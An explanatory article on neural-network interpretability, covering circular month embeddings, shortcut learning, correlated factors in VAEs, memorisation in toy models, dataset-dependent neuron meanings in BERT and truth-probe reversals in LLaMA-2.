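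After every co-occurrence between two months was deleted from the data, the embeddings still put the months in a circle, in the right order. The order could be recovered from other words, because "ski" appears more often with December than with August, and "beach" does the opposite. Adding a few strongly seasonal words to the months was enough to recover the circle, while adding number words was not. So the circle reflects the time of year, which affects many words at once, and doesn't depend on correlations between the months themselves. This is better evidence of real structure than a correlation between two words, because a single odd pairing in the text would hardly change the circle.

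*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) extended the theory to other symmetries. In Bach's chorales, the co-occurrence of chords stays roughly the same when every chord is shifted by the same interval. From this symmetry, the theory predicts where each of the 24 major and minor chords should lie, and the learned embeddings matched the prediction almost perfectly. The researchers also trained embeddings on four old astronomy books. The positions of stars and other objects in these embeddings partly matched their real positions in the sky, so text can capture some of the structure of what it describes. But they chose the books because they were star guides, and under their theory the details of the geometry depend on the text.

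### Structure without correlations

Features can also form a recognizable arrangement when their inputs are uncorrelated. To explain this, Prieto and colleagues distinguish presence-coding from value-coding features. A presence-coding feature records whether something is there, such as the word "cat". A value-coding feature records a number, such as a latitude, that a linear probe can read from the activations. Presence-coding features form circles or clusters only if they are correlated in the data and the model is short of dimensions. Value-coding features form such shapes because the numbers they encode do, just as cities plotted by latitude and longitude form a map.

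They demonstrated this with the 1,000 most populous cities in the United States. A network received two cities and had to output the direction of one from the other, for example that Seattle is north-west of Denver. Each pair appeared only once, so the data did not associate any city with its neighbours. The network still learned coordinates. A probe trained on some of the cities predicted the positions of the rest with an R² of 0.98, where 1 is perfect. The network had been trained on the cities used to test the probe, so this does not show that it could place an unfamiliar one.

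The coordinates also mattered to the task. Accuracy fell from 98% to 93% when the researchers kept only the dimensions that coded them, and to 22% when they removed those dimensions. They got a similar result for a network that adds numbers modulo 113, where the values are sines and cosines and the shape is a circle.

Value-coding is perhaps the clearest way for a shared dimension to reflect a shared property. Seattle and Minneapolis have similar values on the north–south dimension because they are at similar latitudes, whether or not anyone mentions them together. Likewise, if a network coded how symmetrical a shape is, circles and squares would both score high even if no training image contained both.

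Deciding which kind of feature a language model has is harder. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found circles representing days and months in two language models, GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. They used sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to reconstruct activations from a few features in a large learned list, and looked for groups of these features with similar directions. They treat each circle as a single two-dimensional feature. They call such a feature irreducible if no rotation or shift splits it into parts that are statistically independent or never active together.

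Prieto and colleagues reply that compressing twelve ordinary one-dimensional features can also produce a circle, so finding one isn't enough to show that the model represents a continuous value. But Engels and colleagues also found that in Mistral, "very early on Monday" lay closer to Sunday than "Monday" did, and "very late on Monday" lay closer to Tuesday. This suggests a continuous value more than seven separate labels.

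There is also disagreement about what the circles do. Engels and colleagues asked Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B questions such as what day is two days from Monday. In the early layers, replacing the day's position on the circle changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole layer's activations. GPT-2 also has the circles but gets nearly all such questions wrong.

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that the closely related Llama-3.1-8B answers by ordinary addition rather than by moving around the circle. To find the month six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, using the same 28 neurons as in ordinary addition, and later converts 14 to February. When the researchers transferred the intermediate result of such a question into a plain addition problem, the model often output 14 and never a month. They could reliably detect the circle for the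 answer only several layers after the addition. The two findings are compatible if the model uses the circle to identify the month it was given but not to do the sum. Even so, a shape that looks suited to a calculation is not good evidence that the model calculates with it.

### From the training data to other data

The months are a favourable example because the seasons are real and many words depend on them. In general, the geometry only shows that features occurred together in the training data. Prieto and colleagues note that their network learns the correlations of a finite sample, and that interference will not align perfectly with the signal when test samples have different correlations.

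When the network trained on circles and squares that always appear together receives a square alone, it outputs 0.5 for square and 0.5 for circle. It gives the same output for a circle alone. The overlap produced perfect outputs for every training example, but it makes the two shapes indistinguishable when they appear separately. A milder version of this occurs with "Christmas" in the Wikipedia data, where the negative bias that prevents false positives in December also lowers the output for "Christmas" when the word appears in an unusual context.

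The validation results don't test how well the arrangement works on other text, because the validation samples come from the same articles as the training samples. The two sets may even share most of their text. WikiText-103 has about 1.8 million lines and yielded about 1.8 million samples, so the samples seem to be overlapping windows, and a random split would put near-copies in both sets. Prieto and colleagues found similar shapes in other web text, but they trained new networks on it. Their result shows that both collections contain similar correlations, which is good evidence about English text, but it doesn't show that a network trained on one collection would work on the other.

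Readers can also infer too much from the term "constructive". In *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, Costa and Tolooshams (2026) measure the interference between two features by multiplying the overlap of their directions, how often both are active, and how strong they are when both are active. Features that are never active together have a value of zero, however much their directions overlap. A positive value counts as constructive, but Costa and Tolooshams caution that this doesn't imply a better reconstruction, a meaningful feature or any effect on the model's behaviour. Two independent shapes merged on one neuron would also get a positive value because they sometimes appear together by chance, even though the network confuses them whenever one appears alone.

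Features can be arranged sensibly even when the network represents them poorly. Prieto and colleagues looked separately at the words their network reconstructed worst, those with an R² below 0.3, and found that these still formed meaningful clusters. The network had placed a word near the words it usually appears with, but hadn't kept enough information to tell whether that particular word was present.

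If circles and squares share a dimension because they often occur together, we have learned something about the training images and perhaps about shapes. But a pattern in the training data may not hold elsewhere. In a collection written mostly in the northern hemisphere, for example, "Christmas" will tend to occur with snow and winter, and a network that uses those words to reconstruct it will do well on similar text. In Australian newspapers, the same interference would favor winter even though Christmas there comes in summer.

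## How can a limited training set turn a coincidence into a dimension?

The link between Christmas and winter is real, even if it holds only in the northern hemisphere. A small training set can also contain links that arose purely by chance. Suppose a network learns from 10 images, each labelled yes or no, and the images vary in 1,000 attributes that have nothing to do with the label, such as whether the border is dark. If each attribute is an independent fair coin flip for every image, it matches the label on all 10 images with probability 1/2¹⁰, and it reverses the label on all 10 with the same probability. For K attributes and N images, the expected number that predict the label perfectly is

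K × 2/2ᴺ

If each of 1,000 attributes has an independent 50% chance of agreeing with the label on any image, about 2 will agree with it on all 10 images in a set or disagree on all 10. About 21 will agree, or disagree, on at least nine of the 10. With 20 images, the expected number that agree on all or disagree on all falls to about 0.002.

A match like this can produce a neuron that two shapes activate. Suppose the label is "contains a circle or a square", and the images with these shapes happen to be the only ones with a dark border. The network can then get every label right using a neuron that responds to dark borders. This neuron's activation is high for every training image with a circle or a square and low for the rest, so anyone who examined it on these images would mistake it for a "circle or square" neuron.

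Chance matches can persist beyond the few dozen images suggested by the calculation, because it treats attributes as independent coin flips, and in real datasets they aren't. Dependence among attributes does little harm, since it makes chance matches cluster without changing their expected number. Dependence between images is worse. If a photographer takes 1,000 photos in ten sessions, with one label per session, then anything constant within a session, such as the lighting, has only ten independent chances to differ from the label. With 1,000 such attributes, about two will predict the label perfectly on all 1,000 photos.

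Attributes can also depend on the label. Cows usually stand on grass, and a network can learn to detect grass instead of cows. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a network that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did poorly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token on the scan, which helped it predict pneumonia because some hospitals had more pneumonia patients than others. More scans from the same hospitals would only have confirmed this rule. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that even very large datasets usually contain many opportunities for such shortcuts.

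### Stars and moons

Geirhos and colleagues classify the rules a network might learn by where they fail. An overfitted rule fails on new data from the same source, whereas a shortcut fails only when the data change systematically. By this definition, the dark border is overfitting, and another 20 images from the same source would expose it. The lighting in the ten photo sessions is harder to catch, because a random split of the 1,000 photos will put photos from every session in both the training set and the test set, and a rule based on lighting will pass the test.

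One example is a network with three fully connected layers, trained to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars always appeared in the top right or bottom left corner, and moons in the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new images with the same arrangement. When stars and moons could appear in any corner, its accuracy fell to chance, so it had learned location rather than shape.

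At least three rules fit the training images equally well: one based on shape, one on location, and one on the number of white pixels, because the moons were smaller than the stars. Location was probably the easiest for this network to use because a fully connected layer has a separate weight for every pixel. Positive weights on two corners and negative weights on the other two solve the task, whereas recognising a star wherever it appears is much harder. A convolutional network applies the same weights at every position, so it could not use location, as Geirhos and colleagues note, but it could still count white pixels.

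### Which feature a network uses

When two features predict the label equally well, the labels don't determine which one a network uses. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, tested this with images of ten shapes in ten colours and ten textures. In some training sets, two of these features always went together (every triangle was red, for instance), so either one gave the right label. After training the networks, they used probes to measure how well each feature could be read from the activations.

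After training, one of the two features was always much easier for probes to read than the other. Colour was easier to read than shape, and shape was easier than texture, in both image classifiers tested. Shape sometimes became harder to read than before training, even though it predicted the label perfectly. The order was the same in untrained networks, where colour was the easiest to read and texture the hardest. A network's architecture and random starting weights already make some features more accessible, and training tends to amplify those features.

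A network can rely more on an easy feature than on a hard one that predicts the label better. Hermann and Lampinen also trained small networks on lists of 32 ones and zeros. Half of each list contained an easy feature, which a single layer can compute, and the other half a hard one, which takes several layers. The networks relied more on the easy feature when it matched the label 80% of the time and the hard one matched it 90% of the time.

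Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, separated a feature's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it. In one experiment, every image contained a circle and a square, and the colour of each shape gave a clue to the label. A standard image classifier, ResNet-18, relied more on the larger shape when both were equally predictive. When the circle was larger, the classifier was biased towards it even if the square was the better predictor.

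When two clues are correlated, it is sensible to make some use of the weaker one, so bias was defined as the network's reliance on the shortcut minus that of the best possible classifier. In experiments with artificial data, this bias was small in linear networks and larger in networks with a nonlinearity, and it grew with depth. These results were consistent with a mathematical analysis of very wide two-layer networks, in which linear networks had no bias and ReLU networks had some.

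Three papers from 2026 describe availability more precisely. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* finds that networks first learn the features that vary most in the raw data. In its example dataset of red and green handwritten digits, colour alone accounts for about a quarter of the variation between images. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* shows that linear networks learn shortcuts faster and that shortcuts also contribute more to the output after training. In *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, networks relied on a few coarse components of an image even though the fine detail predicted the label better.

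The bias is strong but perhaps avoidable. In 2020, Shah and colleagues paired a handwritten 0 with a photo of a car and a handwritten 1 with a photo of a truck. Every network they trained used only the digit, and replacing the photo made no difference. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) revisits this task and reports that one can find networks that do use the photo.

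A shortcut may dominate a network's activations even when the network has also learned the feature its designers intended. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained networks to output an easy and a hard feature separately. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The features were independent, and the networks got both right on new data. Yet the easy feature accounted for far more of the variation in the activations, and the two directions of greatest variation reflected almost nothing else. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

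### When more data changes the feature

Geirhos and colleagues doubt that larger datasets remove shortcuts, but the coin-flip calculation shows that more images do remove chance matches. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, offer a theory of when extra data helps. They treat learning as finding the shortest description of the training labels. For a rule p and N training examples, the expected length of the description is

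L(p) + N × (average bits per label, given p)

The first term is the information needed to describe the rule, and the second is the information needed to record whatever the rule leaves uncertain. As N grows, the lowest total shifts from simple rules to accurate ones.

For example, suppose the colour of a digit agrees with its label 75% of the time. Specifying the label when the colour is known still takes 0.81 bits on average. If a rule based on the digit's shape is always right but takes 1,000 more bits to describe, it gives a shorter total description after 1,000/0.81, or about 1,230, images. If colour agrees with the label 95% of the time, this takes about 3,500 images. If colour always agrees, the shape rule saves no bits per label, so its total description is never shorter. Extra data therefore has to contain exceptions to the shortcut, which more scans from the same hospitals do not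 supply.

Marty and colleagues tested the theory on small networks that had to decide whether a handwritten digit was below 5. With few images, the networks relied on colour, and with more images they switched to shape. Across many versions of the task, the predicted number of images at the switch correlated with the observed number at 0.976. The real change was gradual, with networks using both features for a while.

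A second version of the task produced the opposite result. The digit gave the correct label only 85% of the time, and colour alone was useless because its meaning depended on which of two groups an image belonged to. A column of pixels at the edge of the image revealed the group, but a network had to memorise 100 random patterns to use it. Networks trained on a moderate amount of data relied on the digit. With more data, they learned the patterns and largely stopped using the digit, so they would fail on images from a new group.

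The theory doesn't explain why colour is easier to learn than shape. Marty and colleagues measured how hard a rule is to learn by how quickly networks of the same kind learned it when no other feature was informative, then used these measurements to predict what happens when the features compete. All the tests used small networks and a simple task, because the measurements require training a great many networks.

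### Size and viewing angle

In these experiments, features compete to predict a label, but correlated features can also share dimensions when there are no labels, as "Christmas" and "December" did in the Wikipedia experiment. Researchers often study this with variational autoencoders (VAEs), which compress an image into a few numbers, called latent dimensions, and reconstruct the image from them. Training also pushes the latent dimensions towards a factorised prior, a fixed distribution in which they are independent of one another. Researchers hoped that each dimension would then represent one factor, such as an object's size or colour. They call such a representation disentangled.

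Locatello and colleagues proved in 2019 that fitting the data cannot guarantee that a model learns a separate dimension for each factor, even when the factors are independent. Suppose size and viewing angle are independent and follow normal distributions with the same variance. Rotating these two dimensions by 45 degrees gives two new ones, each a mixture of size and viewing angle, which are also independent and normally distributed. A model with the mixed dimensions can generate the same images as one with the separate dimensions, so no amount of unlabelled data can distinguish the two models. Learning the separate dimensions therefore requires suitable built-in assumptions or explicit supervision, as Jung, Lee and Hong (2025) note when restating the theorem in *Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias*.

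Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2021), in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, examined what happens when the factors are correlated, in a study of 4,260 models. They drew their training images from three standard collections of simple scenes in which every factor is known, and made one pair of factors in each collection correlated. The probability of a pair of values c₁ and c₂ was proportional to

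exp(−(c₁ − αc₂)²/2σ²)

where α puts the two factors on the same scale. A small σ means a strong correlation. With σ = 0.2, for instance, an object's size usually differed from the size that matched its viewing angle by no more than a fifth of the full range. The other factors varied independently.

For each combination of dataset and correlation strength, they trained 180 VAEs, using six methods designed to produce disentangled dimensions. They then trained decision trees to predict each factor from the latent dimensions and recorded how much each prediction depended on each dimension. To score a pair of factors, they drew a line from every factor to every dimension, weighted by this dependence, and erased all lines with weights below a threshold. The score is the highest threshold at which the remaining lines connect the two factors through shared dimensions. The table gives the average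 scores.

| Pair of factors | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.4 | σ = 0.7 | Uncorrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object size and viewing angle | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Median of other pairs in the same images | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Orientation and horizontal position | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| Median of other pairs in the same images | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Two movements of a robot arm | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
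| Median of other pairs in the same images | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Stronger correlations produced more sharing in all three collections, but the effect was large only for size and viewing angle. The researchers created that correlation by choosing which images to include, since an object's size doesn't determine the camera angle, and the networks reproduced it in their dimensions. In the strongly correlated cases, one dimension typically followed the main trend, from small objects at small angles to large objects at large angles, and another represented deviations from it.

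The usual disentanglement scores showed no clear trend as the correlation grew. They average over all the factors, so one badly mixed pair has little effect on them and is easy to miss from the overall score alone.

### Why the best fit mixes the factors

The methods in this study try to keep factors apart, but Träuble and colleagues prove that the data push the other way. If the latent dimensions are independent and each represents one factor, then the model treats the factors as independent too. It will generate large objects at small angles as often as their separate frequencies imply, although such images hardly ever occur in training. That wastes probability on images that aren't there. The shortfall in the model's fit, measured by the expected log-likelihood, is the divergence

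D(p*(c) ‖ p(c))

between the true distribution of the factors, p*(c), and the one the model implies, p(c). It is zero only if the two distributions are the same, which is impossible when one has correlations and the other does not.

Mixing the factors avoids this loss. Suppose size and angle are normally distributed with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8. Their sum and difference are then independent, so a VAE with one dimension for "size plus angle" and another for "size minus angle" can match the data exactly, while one with a separate dimension for each factor falls short by at least 0.74 bits per image. The mixed dimensions fit better here because the factors are correlated; when the factors are independent, as in Locatello and colleagues' theorem, mixed and separate dimensions can fit equally well.

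The result describes the best possible fit, which training may not reach. At σ = 0.7, the methods still kept the factors mostly apart. The proof also depends on the factorised prior. A model with correlated dimensions could use one dimension for each factor and still match the data. So the sharing comes from combining correlated data with a model that assumes independence. Unlike a chance match, it does not go away with more images of the same kind.

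### Separating the factors again

A network with mixed dimensions can still distinguish the factors. Träuble and colleagues took the model with the best overall score among those trained on strongly correlated size and angle data, and tested it on combinations that had essentially zero probability in training, such as a large object at a small angle. The model reconstructed these images correctly. In the two mixed dimensions, the known combinations formed part of a slanted grid, and the new ones fell where they would if the grid were extended. Four other models behaved similarly, although one of their two correlated factors was the object's colour, which has no natural order. All of these were selected examples, however.

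A few labels can separate size from angle because the information about both is still there. Träuble and colleagues took 100 images with known sizes and angles, found the two dimensions that mattered most for these factors, and fitted a linear regression from the dimensions to the factors. Replacing the two dimensions with the regression's predictions cut the score from 0.38 to 0.17. Using 10,000 labels lowered it only slightly further, to 0.15. At σ = 0.4, 100 labels cut the score from 0.26 to 0.10, close to the level of the other pairs. The method worked less well when the factors were spread over more than two dimensions, or when one factor was a category with no natural order.

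They also trained models on pairs of images that differed in a single factor, without telling the models which one. These models often separated the factors almost perfectly, even though the pairs preserved the correlation in the data. Two images of the same object from slightly different angles show that angle can change while size does not, which unrelated images cannot show as directly.

Full labels are not always enough, however. *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts* (Funke, Vicol and colleagues, 2021) analysed two factors with a correlation of 0.8, each with its own noisy measurement. The best linear estimate of a factor was 0.81 times its own measurement plus 0.14 times the other factor's measurement. Using both measurements reduces the effect of noise as long as the correlation lasts. The estimates explained 91.9% of the variance under the training correlation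 but 87.6% when the factors became independent.

Forcing the dimensions to be independent made the results worse (69.8% and 65.0%), because the factors were not independent in training. Funke and colleagues instead required independence only among examples that share the same value of one factor, which gave 90.9% in both conditions. *Coordinated Disentanglement with Iterative Mode Discovery Under Hidden Correlations* (2026) likewise finds that forcing independence discards information when attributes are correlated. For example, people's identities are correlated with their activities because of their habits.

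Jung and colleagues use no labels and assume instead that combining factors from different images gives a realistic image. Their method swaps some latent dimensions between two images and trains the model so that the result looks realistic and the model can recover the swapped values from it. For attributes such as colour, it scored highest of the methods they compared on DCI, a common disentanglement score. But when Träuble and colleagues measured DCI across all the factors, it showed no clear trend with correlation, so a good DCI score doesn't show that a method separates correlated factors.

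### Storing examples instead of features

The VAEs had plenty of images, but the images lacked variety in how the factors combined. With very few examples, a network may not represent general features at all. In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023) trained the toy model of Elhage and colleagues on limited datasets. They used 10,000 features, each absent 99.9% of the time, so a typical example contained about ten. They scaled every example to the same length and mostly used networks with two neurons.

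With few training examples, the feature directions looked disordered, but the activations for those examples formed a regular polygon with one example at each corner. The network had put examples, rather than features, in superposition. With T examples, each took up 2/T of a dimension, calculated in the same way as a feature's share.

A short calculation shows how this turns a coincidence into a shared direction. Because the features are so rare, two examples seldom have any in common. Let hᵢ be the activations for example i, and xᵢⱼ the strength of feature j in it. The smallest weights that produce these activations give feature j the direction

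wⱼ = Σ xᵢⱼhᵢ

where the sum runs over all training examples. A feature that appears in only one example therefore points in the direction of that example. If a circle and a square both appear in the seventh example and nowhere else, they get exactly the same direction, as if they were one feature. With 100 examples, about 95% of the features that appear at all appear only once.

With many examples, the network instead arranged five of the 10,000 features in a pentagon, like the five shapes in the earlier example, and mostly left out the rest. Between these extremes, neither the features nor the examples formed a clean pattern. As the training set grew, the error on new data rose, then fell once the network began to represent features, an effect called double descent.

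Adam Jermyn, an independent researcher, repeated the experiment and found the same three stages, though his networks began to represent features at about 20,000 examples rather than 5,000. Neither he nor the original researchers could explain the difference. He also found that this threshold depended on how often features occurred, but not on the strength of weight decay. Networks began to represent features once the training set contained each one roughly ten times, though this pattern was less clean in networks with more neurons.

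A network can still memorise an example from a large training set if that example is duplicated. In another of Jermyn's tests, one example appeared five times among 30,000. The network learned four general features and gave the duplicated example its own direction where the fifth feature would normally have been.

Henighan and colleagues left open whether any of this applies to real networks. Later work on image generators suggests part of it does. *Memorization to Generalization* (2025) trained diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise, on datasets of many sizes. The share of generated images that copied a training image started to fall at one critical size and levelled off at another. *Generalization of Diffusion Models Arises with a Balanced Representation Space* (2025) looked inside simple denoising networks. When data were scarce, the weights stored individual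 training images, and a few units had very high activations for a memorised image. A network trained on 10,000 images captured general statistics instead.

How long memorisation lasts as the training set grows depends on the model. *Memorisation, convergence and generalisation in generative models* (2026) measures it in linear models as the overlap between a generated sample and the most similar training example, where 1 means a perfect copy. Without regularisation, the overlap for n very high-dimensional training examples is roughly √(2 log n / n), which gives 0.30 for 100 examples and 0.04 for 10,000. Linear models therefore stop copying almost as soon as they have more than a handful of examples, whereas the toy networks with a ReLU could store hundreds.

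Even in a large dataset, chance pairings can affect rare features. CLIP's 400 million training images must contain circles and squares in many combinations, so a chance pairing in a few images is unlikely to explain neuron 563, though a systematic link between the two shapes remains possible. But a symbol that occurs in one of every 100 million images would appear only about four times. If Jermyn's figure of ten is even roughly right for large networks, such a symbol could share a direction with whatever else was in those four images.

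## Does a meaning found on one dataset hold on another?

The examples a researcher uses to study a network can also mislead, even if the network has learned no coincidence or shortcut from its training data. In one well-known case, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) collected the sentences that most strongly activated individual neurons in BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. Their paper, *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, reports that the pattern these sentences shared depended on which dataset they came from.

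In the same network, neuron 221 had different kinds of top sentences on each dataset. Among questions from the website Quora, they were about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and others. Among Wikipedia passages, they were about events on particular dates, such as an air battle in September 1940 and a record deal in August 2010. In the top sentences from novels, characters took a document from a briefcase, a business card from a pocket and a walkie-talkie from a coat. Someone who had seen only the Quora questions would probably have called neuron 221 a song-title neuron, and more Quora questions would have supported that label.

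### Patterns in random directions

The study used 624,712 sentences from four datasets: Quora questions, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and novels. BERT turns each sentence into an embedding of 768 numbers, and a "neuron" here is one of those numbers. For comparison, Bolukbasi and colleagues also ranked sentences along random directions, which are arbitrary weighted combinations of all 768 numbers.

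Annotators saw ten sentences at a time and decided whether the sentences shared a pattern, such as a topic, a phrase or a similar length. They knew which corpus the sentences came from, but not whether these were top sentences or random ones. Two annotators judged each set. There were 25 sets for neurons, 33 for random directions and 29 of random sentences.

| Sentences shown | Both annotators found a pattern | Only one did | Neither did |
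|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron | 80% | 8% | 12% |
| Top ten for a random direction | 82% | 18% | 0% |
| Ten random sentences | 14% | 38% | 48% |

The top sentences for a neuron clearly have more in common than random sentences do, but so do the top sentences for a random direction, which we have no reason to think the network uses. A pattern among the top sentences is therefore weak evidence that a neuron represents it. As with neuron 563 in CLIP, these activations do not each pass through their own non-linear function, so we expect single neurons to be no more meaningful than mixtures of neurons.

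The patterns also changed from corpus to corpus. The researchers counted an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four corpora. A neuron with one consistent meaning would have only 1. The sample was small, with five to eight neuron sets per corpus, and the researchers checked earlier layers only informally.

One of three reasons Bolukbasi and colleagues give for the illusion is that the corpora occupy different regions of the embedding space. A simple linear classifier could usually identify a sentence's corpus from its embedding, so the top sentences from Quora and Wikipedia start out far apart.

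Another possible explanation is that sentences close together in the embedding space tend to be about similar things. The ten sentences furthest along a direction are often neighbours, so they can share a topic that the direction does not represent. To test this, the researchers compared the distances among a neuron's top sentences with the distances from those sentences to their nearest neighbours. The two sets of distances overlapped more for directions in which annotators had found a pattern (0.026 on a scale from 0 to 1) than for the others (0.010). The difference was statistically significant overall, but both overlaps were small.

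The remaining reason is that people see patterns that aren't there. One annotator found 23 patterns in 40 directions, while another found 40 patterns in 25.

A few odd sentences also appeared in the top ten for many neurons. In the Quora dataset, the 1% of questions furthest from all the others filled 48% of the top-ten places, and one question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was in the top ten for 56 neurons. These outliers don't explain the illusion, since it persisted when the researchers left out the most distant 10% of sentences.

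### Global, dataset-level and local concepts

Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguish three ways in which an embedding space can represent a concept:

- A global concept has a direction that works everywhere. From any starting point, moving in that direction leads to more and more sentences with the concept.
- A dataset-level concept also has a direction, but the direction has this meaning only in the region where one dataset's examples lie.
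- A local concept is a cluster of similar sentences with no direction along which the concept becomes more common.

A neuron that mixes two features can appear to have a different dataset-level concept on each dataset. Suppose its activation is 0.6 times the number of circles and squares in an image plus 0.8 times the image's brightness. In a set of equally bright line drawings, the images with the most circles and squares activate it most. In a set of landscape photographs with hardly any of these shapes, the brightest images do. A label based on either set would not predict the neuron's activation on the other, even though its formula is the same for both.

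To look for global concepts in BERT without relying on annotators, the researchers counted tokens (words, parts of words or punctuation marks). For each neuron, they sorted the sentences of a corpus by activation, divided them into five equal groups, and counted how often each token occurred in each group. If a token's count only rises or only falls across the five groups, the neuron's direction is probably related to that token. They did this for the 915 tokens that occurred at least 100 times in every corpus, which gives about 703,000 neuron-token pairs.

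Within a single corpus, 23% to 30% of the pairs changed steadily in this way. Between 7% and 11% did so in both of two corpora, 3% to 4% in all of three, and 1.9% in all four. So more than nine in ten of the relationships found in one corpus were absent from at least one of the others. Of all pairs, 7.4% changed steadily in both the novels and the question-answering passages, but about a fifth of these rose in one corpus and fell in the other.

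About 13,000 of the 703,000 pairs (1.9%) passed the test in all four corpora, far more than chance would produce. Five counts can come in 120 different orders, and two of these steadily rise or fall, so a token unrelated to a neuron passes in one corpus 1.7% of the time. That rate is close to 1.9%, but the chance of passing in four unrelated corpora is (1/60)⁴, or about one in 13 million, so we would expect no such pairs among 703,000.

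If the neurons had real relationships to tokens, but independent ones in each corpus, 0.5% of pairs would pass in all four corpora (the product of the four single-corpus rates). Only an eighth of those, or 0.06% of all pairs, would change in the same direction every time. The observed figure is about 1.6%, some 25 times higher, so BERT does have some directions with a consistent relationship to the text.

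It is less clear what these neurons represent. The tokens with the most such neurons were very common, such as the quotation mark, "can", "is" and "are". A neuron that tracked sentence length could produce steady changes in many common words.

### Labels that depend on the test images

Changes much smaller than a new corpus can also affect a neuron's apparent meaning. Srivastava, Oikarinen and Weng (2023), in *Corrupting Neuron Explanations of Deep Visual Features*, studied two programs that automatically label the neurons of image classifiers. Network Dissection compares the parts of each image that activate a neuron with regions marked as "bus", "bed" and so on, and chooses the concept with the greatest overlap. MILAN takes the images that activate a neuron most and writes a short description of them, favouring descriptions that fit these images better than they fit neurons in general.

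The researchers added random noise to the images used for labelling but did not change the network. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.01 to 0.05 on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, which is too little for a person to notice. The table gives the share of neurons whose label changed in the last convolutional layer of VGG16, a network trained to recognise types of places.

| Standard deviation of the noise | Network Dissection | MILAN |
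|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.8% | 18.4% |
| 0.02 | 6.1% | 28.7% |
| 0.05 | 17.6% | 41.8% |

For MILAN, a program decided whether two descriptions meant the same thing. The researchers judged 500 pairs by hand and set the program's cut-off so that false alarms and missed changes balanced. Some individual decisions will be wrong, but the total number of changes should be roughly right.

Both methods labelled the same neurons, so much of the instability must come from the labelling rather than the neurons. Labels were more stable in earlier layers. With Network Dissection, noise of 0.02 changed no labels in a layer near the middle of the network.

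A neuron's label can also depend on a small part of the test set. Srivastava and colleagues changed one neuron's label from "bus" to "bed" by deliberately making tiny edits to 2,532 of 63,296 images.

### Why a truth direction can reverse

A researcher can avoid guessing a neuron's meaning from its top examples by choosing a property first, labeling examples that have it or lack it, and training a probe on the activations. This doesn't guarantee that the probe's direction represents the chosen property, because other properties may match the labels in the training examples, and the probe may rely on those.

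Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, trained probes on LLaMA-2, a family of language models, to tell true statements from false ones. One dataset had statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", and another had similar statements with "not" added. In some layers, the direction from false to true in one dataset was opposite to that in the other. Marks and Tegmark suggest that the model represents both truth and "close association", which is high for Paris and France with or without the "not".

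A simplified version shows how this causes a reversal. Let t be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let a be +1 if the city and country belong together and −1 if they don't. Suppose the activations are

h = t·u + a·v

where u and v are directions at right angles. In statements without "not", a always equals t, so the average difference between true and false statements points along u + v. In statements with "not", a equals −t, and the difference points along u − v. A probe that uses u + v gives a statement with "not" the score

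t(|u|² − |v|²)

The probe works only if truth is a stronger feature than association. If the two are equally strong, the score is zero for every statement. If association is stronger, the score has the wrong sign, and the probe classifies true statements as false. In one LLaMA-2 model, the two directions were opposite in early layers, then at right angles, and eventually aligned, as we would expect if truth gradually became stronger than association.

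Training on both datasets removes the problem. Association then matches the label half the time and is opposite to it the other half, so the average difference between true and false statements points along u alone. Marks and Tegmark found that probes trained on statements and their opposites transferred better.

"The Geometry of Truth" tested whether truth probes just detect probable text. Given "The city of Paris is not in", LLaMA-2-70B rates "France" the most probable country, so the probable sentence is false. For comparison, the paper trained probes on non-factual text that ended in either a likely or an unlikely word. These probes worked well on statements about Spanish vocabulary, where true sentences are also probable, but did worse than chance on some datasets where true sentences are improbable. The truth probes must therefore have relied on something besides probability.

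The direction a probe finds depends on the model's training as well as on the probe. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports a test of probes on statements about animals with Llama-3.1-8B. It used AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The probes scored 1.0 on the trained model but only 0.50 to 0.58 on a copy with random weights. The probes could be detecting truth, association or both in the trained model.

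### Layers, tasks and prompts

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, tracked the reversal across the 32 layers of an instruction-trained version of the same Llama model. From layer 4 on, a probe trained on the city statements was almost perfect on new statements of the same kind. On statements with "not", its AUROC was close to 0 in layers 4 to 10 and high in the middle layers.

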